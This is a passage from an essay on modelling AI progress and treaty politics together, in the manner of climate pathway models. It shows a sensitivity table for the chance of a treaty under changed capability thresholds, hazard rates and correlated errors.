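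That speed is the main reason not to copy the climate method completely. The pathways largely omit how warming would change society, which is tolerable when the effects build up over decades. Omitting how AI progress changes politics would remove the gates, and with them the reason to build a coupled model. A modeller can still build the parts separately but has to run them together, one month at a time. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to examine influential AI models as critically as climate models, by attacking their assumptions, varying their inputs and comparing their predictions with outcomes.

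### Checks to publish with the results

A reader can judge a coupled model only by seeing how its results change with its assumptions. In the earlier example, a treaty becomes possible at a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) and impossible at one working year (2,000 hours). The horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, and the treaty hazard between the two thresholds is 0.3 a year.

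| Assumption changed | Chance of a treaty before the deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Opening threshold halved / doubled | 34% / 21% |
| Closing threshold halved / doubled | 21% / 34% |
| Horizon doubles every 131 days | 32% |
| Hazard halved / doubled | 15% / 48% |
| Opening gate removed | 40% |

A factor-of-two error in either threshold matters less here than the same error in the hazard. This is inconvenient because forecasters have far better data on time horizons than on treaties, and more precise capability measurements would barely narrow the range.

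Removing a gate tests whether it affects the result. Without the opening gate, which assumes that governments will not act before the horizon reaches a month, they could sign from September 2026 onwards, and the chance of a treaty rises from 28% to 40%. Removing the deadline as well, which assumes that negotiations become impossible at a one-year horizon, raises the chance of a treaty by the end of 2030 to 73%. A reader who doubts that second assumption has little reason to rely on the 28%.

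Errors can also be correlated. If three estimates of a date are each typically wrong by six months, their average is typically wrong by 3.5 months if the errors are independent, but by 5.6 months if they have a correlation of 0.8. The methods in the AI Futures Project's November update are closer to the second case because most of them share data from Anthropic.

The same applies across the two halves of the model. Suppose the window for a treaty is equally likely to last six months or two years, and the hazard is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.45. If the two are unrelated, the chance of a treaty is 28%. If fast progress frightens governments into acting, so that the high hazard always comes with the short window, the chance is 23%. If fast progress makes them race, so that the high hazard always comes with the long window, the chance is 33% overall but only 7% when the window is short. Modelers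 who report a single average should therefore also report the chance of a treaty separately for fast and slow progress.
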